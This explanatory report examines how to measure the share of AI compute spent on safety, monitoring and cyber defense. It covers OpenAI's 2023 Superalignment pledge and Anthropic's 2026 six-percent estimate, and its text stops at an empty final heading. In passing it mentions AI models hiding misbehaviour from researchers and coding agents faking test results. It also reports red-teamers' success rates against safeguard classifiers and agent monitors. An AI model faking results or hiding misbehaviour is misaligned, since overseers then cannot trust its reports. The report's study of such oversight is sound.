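# Measuring how much of the world's AI inference goes to safety and defense

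## What would have to be counted

Every use of an AI model occupies specialised chips in a data center, and part of that computing power, or compute, goes to protective work. Companies use AI models to monitor other AI models, programmers use them to find holes in software before attackers do, and researchers use them to study how AI systems go wrong. The safety and defense share is the compute used for this work divided by a stated total. Nobody publishes that share for the world. A few companies have published figures for parts of their own operations, but each divides a different quantity by a different total, so nobody can add or compare the figures as they stand.

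People want this number partly because they distrust companies' promises to devote compute to safety work, which outsiders can check only against a count of where the compute went. They also worry about whether safety research will keep up as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, a question raised in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The paper suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because its progress is harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers may not know whether their methods are improving. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, now publishes some measurements, including how it allocates compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the public and governments need better visibility into what happens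 inside those labs.

Some people also want to limit how much compute goes into making models more capable. IFP, an American think tank, proposes "pacing": if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources out of it and into other uses, such as serving customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers an argument for why such a limit would bite. He borrows a simple model in which

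software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45,

where the labor may be human or AI. Researchers supply ideas and compute tests them, so neither gets far alone. With labor held fixed, halving R&D compute in this model slows progress by about 27 percent. The exponents are one modeller's choice, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not hang on them. A regulator enforcing a limit of this sort would need the share going to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able, and the same ledger would yield the safety share.

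### Inference and its units

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, either for customers (external inference) or for the company itself (internal inference, which includes its own coding and research agents). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, and one with 27 billion needs about 54 billion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to compare how much compute different monitors need.

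Training and inference overlap more than these definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, a model produces huge numbers of attempted answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Producing these attempts is inference, even though it happens during training. Dean and Larsen (2026) count it as internal inference in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for public reports on how companies divide their compute. Chan and colleagues list post-training, the stage where most reinforcement learning happens, as a separate use of compute. Two companies could honestly report quite different amounts of inference just because they classify these attempts differently.

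The count also needs a unit. Counting chips measures capacity, some of which is always idle because chips are kept as spares, under repair or in new racks not yet switched on. Companies' own records usually use the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip in use or reserved for one hour. Because chips differ greatly in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The conversion takes some judgment, since a newer chip may outperform the H100 by different factors in raw arithmetic and memory speed. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

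Tokens and dollars are easy to count. *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers use around $600 worth of tokens a day each, and that some use more than $7,000. But the dollar figure depends on the price of tokens. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) values the researchers' use at API prices, the rates outside customers would pay to use the models through software. If OpenAI halved those rates, the dollar measure of use would halve too, even if the chips were just as busy. Kilowatt-hours measure the electricity the machines draw, regardless of what work they are doing.

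A small example shows how much the unit matters. Suppose a large model processes 41 million tokens for a customer's job in 310 GPU-hours, and a small monitor then reads the same tokens in 8 GPU-hours. (The figures are invented, modeled on a sample log in Dean and Larsen's proposal.) The large model runs on newer chips, each equivalent to two H100s and drawing 1.2 kilowatts, while the monitor runs on H100s drawing 0.7 kilowatts each. The list prices per million tokens are $50 for the large model and $1 for the monitor.

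| Unit | Customer's job | Monitor | Monitor's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 41 million | 41 million | 50% |
| GPU-hours | 310 | 8 | 2.5% |
| H100-equivalent hours | 620 | 8 | 1.3% |
| Dollars at list price | 2,050 | 41 | 2.0% |
| Kilowatt-hours | 372 | 5.6 | 1.5% |

Token counts are the outlier because they ignore the size of the model, and the gap between them and the other measures can be far wider than this. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe a monitor called a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers the main model has already computed while producing its answer. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters. A company could run such a probe on every token it serves and report that it monitors 100 percent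 of its traffic, while using almost no extra compute.

H100-equivalent hours are the best available unit for measuring a share of compute, and GPU-hours are a fair substitute where the chips are alike. Governments already use compute as a measure for similar reasons. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or could soon. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A share is harder to establish than the single-model total used in that rule, because someone has to decide what each job was for.

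### What belongs in the numerator

Four kinds of work count as protective here.

Monitoring means using AI models to check the inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions of other AI models. A common example is the safeguard classifier, which screens a chatbot conversation and blocks it if the user is trying to get instructions for a weapon. Companies also monitor their own agents, for instance by having another model read an agent's step-by-step reasoning before the agent acts.

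Cyber defense means finding and fixing software flaws, and detecting or stopping attacks on computer systems. It includes a volunteer asking a model to look for security holes in a free software library they maintain. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) credits defenders using Claude with finding more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, but this figure doesn't show how many GPU-hours the work took. Much of this work can also be hard for an AI company to identify, because its customers are the ones doing it. In the categories that Dean and Larsen propose, the volunteer's security check would fall under "serving customers", along with homework and marketing copy.

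Safety research studies how AI systems misbehave and how to prevent it. For example, a researcher might run a new model through ten thousand test conversations to see how often it lies about having finished a task. Generating those conversations uses inference, and so does grading them with a second model.

Verification covers two activities. One is checking that a claim about a computation is true, as when an auditor reruns a sample of a company's logged jobs to see whether the log is accurate. States would need this kind of verification before they could rely on a treaty about AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) accordingly defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. The other is using a computer to prove that software behaves as specified, for example that the program controlling a train's doors can never open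 them while the train is moving.

"Defense" here means protection by anyone, not military use, although the two overlap. If a defense ministry runs a model to spot intruders on its own network, those GPU-hours count, but GPU-hours it uses to pick targets or break into a foreign network do not. A "defense" line in a government budget will usually include both kinds of use.

### Three totals to divide by

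The published percentages use different denominators, and readers easily mistake one for another.

One denominator is a company's R&D compute, meaning all the compute it uses to develop models, including for experiments, training and research agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports a figure of this kind. The total excludes compute used to serve customers but includes safety research, since Chan and colleagues define AI R&D to include research on safety and security as well as capabilities.

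A second denominator is the inference that the monitors watch. Dividing the compute used for monitoring by this quantity gives the monitoring overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* puts it at roughly 20 percent. The share of a company's compute that goes to monitoring also depends on how much of its inference the monitors cover. If they cover a tenth of it at an overhead of 15 percent, they use compute equal to 1.5 percent of the company's inference. OpenAI did not publish the coverage, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) points out. Even with complete coverage, an overhead differs slightly from a share because its denominator excludes the monitors' own compute. An overhead of 25 percent, for example, is 20 percent of the combined compute.

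A hypothetical company with 100,000 H100-equivalents shows how much these figures can differ. It uses 60,000 for R&D, including 3,000 for safety research. Another 32,000 serve customers, 4,000 run safeguard classifiers over all of that traffic, and 4,000 sit idle. The company could truthfully report that safety takes 5 percent of its R&D compute, that monitoring uses 12.5 percent as much compute as the inference it protects, or that safety research and monitoring together take 7 percent of its total computing capacity.

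The third denominator is all AI inference in the world, which no single company can measure from its own records. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half, so full disclosure by all of them would probably still have left most of it unaccounted for. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest, so these shares have probably changed since. The estimate also combines research, training and inference. Calculating a share of inference would require removing training from both the numerator and the denominator, because the safety researchers in the imaginary company above do some training too.

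### Mixed purposes and double counting

Even if everyone agreed on the unit and the total, much of the work would still be hard to classify as protective or other. In the standard example, from Chan and colleagues, a system that finds software vulnerabilities strengthens both defenders and attackers. The compute logs for the two uses may look identical until someone fixes or exploits the flaw. Safety and capabilities also overlap. A method that stops a coding agent from faking its test results makes the agent both safer and a better product.

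Dean and Larsen count any compute with some benefit to capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also serves safety. This suits their aim of stopping companies from passing off capabilities research as safety work, but it is too strict for measuring protection because it excludes much useful safety work. Counting every mixed job as safety would instead overstate a company's safety work. Publishing both totals would at least give a lower and an upper bound, and the gap between them would show how much the result depends on how mixed jobs are labeled.

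Double counting is an easier problem to fix. Suppose a safety team runs an experiment that takes 100 GPU-hours, and a monitor watching the experiment uses another 5. If the safety team reports all 105 and the monitoring team reports its 5, adding the reports gives 110 GPU-hours of protective work, though only 105 were used. The log that Dean and Larsen propose gives every monitoring job its own entry, with a pointer to the workloads it watches, so an accountant can count each hour once. No such pointers connect one company's records to another's. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud provider, both may report the same hours, and a world total built from their reports would count them twice.

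### Spending is not protection

Even a perfect count would measure effort rather than protection, and the best evidence that the two can diverge comes from safeguard classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's system while paid testers tried to get past them to forbidden information about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The second version used 50 percent more compute than the first, and testers found about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt. The newest version used only 3.5 percent as much compute as the first, yet the rate fell further, from 0.0187 to 0.0051 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts.

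The reduction in compute came from using a linear probe to screen all traffic and sending only about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same change as a fall in added compute from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent. The robustness figures deserve some caution, because they are based on very few vulnerabilities (13 for the first version, one for the newest) and the versions guarded different Claude models. The compute figures do not depend on those counts. A company that made this switch would report a much lower monitoring share in the same year that its safeguards, on the available evidence, improved, so a rule requiring a minimum share would have penalised it for the improvement.

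## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised computing power for the work. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) first says that OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later says that the compute is for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years, and that OpenAI expects "many teams to contribute".

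OpenAI made a promise about compute because its research plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, and then run it on a vast scale. Once such a system existed, much of the pledged compute might therefore have gone to inference. Two weeks after the announcement, Leike told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI would want to use an enormous amount of compute to run the system at that stage.

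Leike also explained in that interview that "secured" compute meant everything OpenAI had or had ordered at the time, but not later purchases. A sceptical listener had asked whether a fifth of the 2023 amount might look small once OpenAI had bought far more chips. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which it raised by much more than a factor of three. That may well have been true, but it did not address what share of OpenAI's future compute would go to alignment. Wiblin's introduction to the episode left out the limit to secured compute and referred to 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources.

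OpenAI also named no unit, so the 20 percent could refer to chips, GPU-hours or dollars. It set no amount for any given year, though Leike told Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the four years ran to mid-2027. It did not name anyone to check, either. It did limit which work counted, by describing the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current models, misuse and bias. But the compute was not reserved for the team. Leike told Wiblin that another group might take a method the team had developed, scale it up and use much of the compute itself.

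### What Fortune reported

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers who needed more between revisions could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

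One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute coming in the fourth.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had publicly answered the criticisms Leike made when he left, but the parts of their answer that Kahn quotes are about testing and security, not compute.

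Kahn's sources were anonymous and gave no figure in GPU-hours, but five of them supported Leike's complaint, made under his own name, that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Most said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. This is good evidence that the team ran short. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the sources knew what one team received, while the promise covered a problem that several teams might work on until mid-2027.

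In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published. NDTV reported that OpenAI said it would keep the promise. The senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so they did not get one. Altman then posted that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company". This was a looser promise than the 2023 pledge because it covers work such as screening ChatGPT conversations for misuse, a kind of work that OpenAI had listed in 2023 as separate from the pledge.

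### How far apart the readings are

For a fast-growing company, "20 percent each year" can mean forty times as much compute as "5 percent a year", rather than four times as much, depending on what total each percentage is taken from.

One difficulty is that "compute secured" describes a stock of chips, while research uses chip time. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips in mid-2023 and triples its compute every year. One chip running for a year supplies one chip-year, so the 2023 stock supplies 100,000 chip-years annually. The company could give safety research a fifth of a single year's output from that stock, spread equally over four years. Or it could give safety researchers a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years. The most generous option is to give them a fifth of whatever compute the company has each year. The table shows each option in thousands of chip-years, with its share of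 the company's compute in brackets.

| Year from July | Company's compute | A fifth of one year's output, spread over four years | A fifth of the 2023 chips, kept for four years | A fifth of each year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2024 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 2025 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) |
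| All four years | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered only compute it had secured by that July, which rules out the last column. Many people who heard "20 percent of OpenAI's compute" probably had that column in mind anyway.

The pledge is easier to keep if OpenAI delays most of the work. If the company used 1,000 chip-years on safety in each of the first three years and left the other 17,000 for the fourth, that final portion would take only 0.6 percent of its compute that year. Its safety researchers would have had almost no compute until then. There could be a legitimate reason for such a schedule, since an automated researcher would use little compute until it was built. But Kahn's sources said the team had experiments it wanted to run, and that its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

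### Counting publications instead

Outsiders don't have figures from the companies, but they can count what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while DeepMind's index starts in 2023.

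Finke gave one of Google's Gemini models only the title of each publication and asked for the probabilities that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a publication as safety research if the safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share had changed over time. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Anthropic's decline surprised Finke, given the company's reputation for putting safety first. He suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams had become more vocal.

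Finke acknowledged the count's weaknesses when he cross-posted it to a discussion forum, calling it an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. The count also treats a blog post on a company's front page and an entry in a paper index as one publication each, although the two are different things.

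Readers of the cross-post found further problems that push the safety share down. One pointed out that Finke's program had missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of work in the natural sciences, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research than it would be among language-model projects alone.

The most damaging objection, from the same reader, was that the estimate should measure the share of work on frontier language models that goes to safety, and that companies publish little of that work, which pushes the estimate up. Finke replied that he would have expected successful results to come out after about six months. The reader answered that frontier companies rarely share research that helps improve their best models, though many still publish safety work that is commercially useful.

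This secrecy can have a large effect. A company with 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects might publish 8 of the safety projects and 18 of the others. Safety would then make up 10 percent of its projects but 31 percent of its publications. If the company became more secretive and published only 9 of the capabilities projects, the safety share of its publications would rise to 47 percent with no change in the research. Growing secrecy could explain part of OpenAI's upward trend, but it is impossible to tell from a count of titles whether it does.

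Publication counts also ignore how much compute each project used. A paper that took one researcher and a few chips counts the same as one that used thousands of chips for a month. Correcting for this requires the company's own compute records. Anthropic used its records to estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, a figure EconoTimes reported.

### Later calls for a fixed share

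People have kept proposing target shares. In November 2026, ptd, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, called for companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as the models improve further. The proposal appeared in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The ECI combines results from many tests into one score, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The threshold of 205 is just below 210, the score at which AI would outperform top human experts according to one forecasting model.

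The 25 percent comes from nuclear power. ptd reads industry sources as showing that safety accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs, and took the midpoint. ptd justifies the threshold by comparing AI attacks with Chernobyl, which caused about $700 billion in damage. The most damaging AI attack so far, which ptd takes to be a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, caused $3 billion to $6 billion. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, so going from 169 to 205 would multiply it by almost 150 and raise the Binance losses to between $440 billion and $880 billion.

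ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. The step from nuclear plants to AI is weaker still, because the cost of making a reactor safe says little about how much compute safety researchers could put to good use. As a commitment, though, the proposal improves on OpenAI's in one respect: anyone can look up a model's score and see whether the promise has come due.

The phrase "25% compute for safety" still doesn't specify what the 25% is a share of. For the imaginary company in the previous section, a quarter of R&D compute would be 15,000 H100-equivalents, and a quarter of total compute would be 25,000. The company would also need to know whether its safeguard classifiers count toward the 25%.

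A pledge to devote a set share of compute to safety leaves open who gives up that compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research, using an economic model in which safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Taking compute from customers and concentrating the safety work early lowers that chance from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, depending on the assumed starting point. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research does at most one percentage point better. Because the starting probabilities are assumptions, these results are not forecasts, but they suggest that any pledge should specify the timing of safety work, which OpenAI's did not.

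Dean and Larsen instead propose limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The compute it frees might not go to safety. In their illustration of a milder limit, capabilities R&D falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute. Serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, while R&D with little benefit to capabilities rises only from 4 to 11 percent.

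Dean and Larsen define their terms much better than the 2023 pledge did. They specify GPU-hours, name the categories and want an outside auditor to check the result. Even so, they concede that capabilities work is hard to define crisply. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out conditions for a usable definition. Limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these conditions but leave no room for safety research. They prefer a narrower definition that errs towards counting unclear cases as capabilities work.

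Superalignment would have been hard to classify under any such definition. Leike told Filan that part of an automated alignment researcher's job would be ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments. He accepted that such a model could also help make AI more capable, though he thought alignment would gain more because fewer people worked on it. The rule that Dean and Larsen propose for mixed work does not consider which side gains more, so much of the compute that OpenAI pledged to safety could have counted as capabilities work.

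## Anthropic's one-week count of safety research compute

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and July 20. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, which concerned future compute, the estimate covered compute Anthropic had already used. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading AI companies to coordinate on slowing down. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) presents the release as adding specifics to that plan. He quotes Anthropic as saying it tracks compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed using such figures to reserve compute for safety work and to limit how much compute AI research agents may have.

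The 6 percent is a share of R&D compute, not of all the compute Anthropic uses. If R&D took half of a company's compute, 6 percent of R&D compute would be 3 percent of the total, and if R&D took three quarters, it would be 4.5 percent. Three quarters is plausible, since Gan cites one frontier lab where, according to its 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The 6 percent is also not a share of inference, because R&D compute includes training runs.

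### From chip records to a percentage

A count like this starts from records of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Someone excludes the jobs that served customers, labels each remaining job as safety or capabilities, adds up the chip time under each label, and calculates the ratio. Labeling is the hard part, because an hour spent testing whether a model lies may look much the same in the records as an hour spent testing whether it can do calculus.

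*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the fullest news account of Anthropic's counting rules. Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it excluded safety work that also made models more capable, as well as the compute that runs its safeguard classifiers. The article does not report who or what assigned the labels, or whether they went to single jobs or to whole teams. The difference could matter a good deal, because team labels would count a safety experiment run by a product team as capabilities and a coding tool built by the safety team as safety.

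IT之家 gives more detail about the labeling for another measurement in the same release, the share of Anthropic's R&D that AI does. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks. A separate Claude model then graded AI's part in them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

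A company could label its compute in a similar way, by having a model read the code and notes for each job. This would cost far less than paying people to read them all. But how good the company's safety record looks would then depend on labels from its own model, so an outsider would want to regrade a sample by hand. The method would also have to weight each job by its chip time. Otherwise, a thousand small safety tests would outweigh one training run that used more chip time than all of them combined.

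Anthropic's count covers safety research, but its protective work also includes monitoring its own agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors check work that agents have finished and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach human reviewers. All of this monitoring uses inference, but the article doesn't make clear whether the 6 percent includes any of it.

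### Mixed-purpose work and classifiers

Counting mixed-purpose work as capabilities can have a large effect on the result, because the capabilities total is so much bigger than the safety total. Take 100 units of R&D compute, of which 6 went to safety and 94 to capabilities. Suppose a tenth of the 94 was mixed-purpose work, which is 9.4 units. Crediting half of that to safety adds 4.7 units, and the safety share rises from 6 percent to 10.7 percent. In general,

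safety share (%) = 6 + 94 × (mixed fraction of capabilities compute) × (fraction of mixed work credited to safety).

The news accounts give no figure for how much of Anthropic's work was mixed, so the table tries several.

| Capabilities compute that is mixed-purpose | Safety share, half of it credited | Safety share, all of it credited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 15.4% |
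| 20% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| 30% | 20.1% | 34.2% |

If a fifth of the capabilities work were mixed and Anthropic credited all of it to safety, the company would almost reach the 25 percent that ptd wants companies to promise, at least if ptd's percentage refers to R&D compute. If 30 percent were mixed, it would pass one third. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use. A third of spending is not quite the same as a third of compute, because spending also covers salaries. Still, a company could appear to reach either target without reallocating any compute.

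Comparisons with models of AI development are just as sensitive to how compute is classified. The scenario Gan uses as a baseline gives 50 percent of a lab's compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety therefore takes 9 percent of R&D compute, about 1.5 times the share Anthropic reported. Counting about 3 percent of Anthropic's capabilities compute as safety research would close that gap.

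The treatment of mixed work also affects what a safety quota would achieve. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. If it does, compute reserved for safety also helps speed up development of the models that the research is supposed to make safe. A regulator would want to know how much of the compute labeled as safety has this side effect, and Anthropic's strict rule should keep that amount low.

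Anthropic's estimate leaves out the safeguard classifiers, so it understates how much compute goes to protection, though including them would not necessarily raise the share. Classifiers screen customers' traffic, so their compute is part of serving customers, not R&D. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 6 for safety, and another 50 for serving customers, including 0.5 for classifiers. Adding only the classifiers gives 6.5 units out of 100.5, or about 6.5 percent. Including the rest of the customer compute in the total gives 6.5 out of 150, or about 4.3 percent. One advantage of leaving classifiers out is that the 6 percent would not fall if Anthropic switched to a classifier that used less compute but protected people equally well.

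### The disputed 12 percent

Anthropic published a second figure for the same week, about 12 percent, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety research took about 12 percent of the compute used in AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D took about 12 percent of all of Anthropic's R&D compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety research.

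If IT之家 is right, safety accounted for 12 percent of the compute used by AI-driven work, twice its 6 percent share of Anthropic's R&D compute as a whole. AI-driven work could then have used at most half of the R&D compute, since 12 percent of anything more than half would exceed that 6 percent. If it used a quarter, for example, its safety part would be 3 percent of all R&D compute. The other 3 percent would come from the remaining three quarters, 4 percent of which would go to safety.

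If EconoTimes is right, the 12 percent is the share of compute that a limit on research agents would apply to, and it is almost no guide to what the agents were working on. Safety research could have used anywhere from none to half of their compute.

IT之家's version would be more useful for measuring inference, because research agents run on inference. It would be the closest available figure for the share of a company's internal inference that goes to safety research, though it would be inexact if the compute for AI-driven work includes training runs that the agents start.

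There are reasons to believe either outlet. IT之家 published within hours of the release and reported Anthropic's exclusions and caveats in some detail. EconoTimes published a much shorter piece five weeks later, but its version fits the purpose of the release well, because anyone who wants to limit the share of compute going to research agents needs to know the current share. Neither outlet quotes the sentence in which Anthropic gives the figure. The finding that Claude led 26 percent of R&D work in August does not help decide between them, because it does not measure chip time. Both outlets agree on the 6 percent, so that figure is safer to cite.

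### What one week can show

Anthropic calls its figures a snapshot and expects them to shift if AI companies coordinate on slowing down. They could also shift a lot without coordination, because large training runs start and finish. For example, a company might use 100 units of R&D compute in a week, with 6 going to safety and 40 to one large training run. If the run finishes and the company uses those chips to serve customers the following week, its R&D compute falls to 60 units. Safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though safety researchers still have only 6 units.

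A company that chooses which week to report after the week is over can choose one that makes it look good. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but a reporting schedule fixed in advance would remove the doubt.

Even a long series of weekly shares would need figures for total compute beside it. In Gan's scenario, a lab's computing capacity doubles every six months. If its safety share fell from 6 to 4 percent of R&D compute over that time, and R&D compute grew at the same rate as total capacity, safety researchers would still have a third more compute than before. Gan's model assumes that what safety researchers learn depends on their share of compute, not the amount. That seems too simple for many experiments, since a test that needs a thousand chips needs them however many the rest of the company is using. But bigger and more capable models may need more testing, and then a constant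 amount of compute would provide less and less safety.

Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute is not a direct measure of the company's overall effort on safety. For example, a company might spend $80 million on R&D compute and $20 million on researchers. If safety received 6 percent of the compute and a quarter of the researchers' pay, it would get $9.8 million, nearly 10 percent of the $100 million total. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the number of researchers as well as the distribution of compute. They also warn that no single measure captures how far AI has automated research or what the effects are.

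The caution is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with a low share. A low share can mean that safety researchers needed little compute, or that they asked for more and did not get it. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune that a shortage of chips had stalled their more ambitious ideas. A company could help outsiders distinguish the two cases by also publishing how much compute its safety teams had requested.

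### Figures from other companies

Six months before Anthropic's release, Chan and colleagues listed the distribution of compute among their proposed measurements and judged it "relatively straightforward" for companies to track. Gan points out that outsiders can detect and quantify compute, but that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder. These views are compatible. A company can probably tell easily from its records how much compute went to training and how much to serving customers, but an auditor checking a safety share would also need a record of what each job was for, kept in a form that someone outside the team could test.

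Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments set up systems for companies to report the distribution confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a company that gives little compute to safety. If three companies of equal size gave 9, 8 and 1 percent of their R&D compute to safety, the published figure would be 6 percent, and outsiders wouldn't know that one company gave only 1 percent.

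Anthropic published its figure, probably without giving away much. Rivals can learn little from a single percentage for a week two months in the past, but they could learn more from weekly figures published promptly. If a company's safety compute usually held steady and its safety share suddenly dropped from 6 to 4 percent, a competitor could work out that total R&D compute had grown by half, and might guess that a large training run had begun.

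Anthropic has been protective of such information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

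A similar arrangement could work for a safety share. An evaluator would see the job records and publish only whether the percentage was accurate. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgment about the labels. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its data so that they can monitor measurements like these.

No other leading AI company appears to have published the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety. OpenAI's figure of roughly 20 percent measures monitoring overhead, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6 percent. This lack of published data is typical of the field. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research center, evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers its own measurements prototypes,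 and that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks.

Outsiders can estimate the totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI each use for R&D and inference, including on chips rented from other companies. If such an estimate put Anthropic's R&D at 500,000 H100-equivalents (an invented number), 6 percent would be 30,000. An error of up to a fifth in the estimate would put the result between 24,000 and 36,000. Different ways of counting mixed-purpose work produce a wider range than that. There is no published percentage to multiply by for the other four developers.

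## OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring costs

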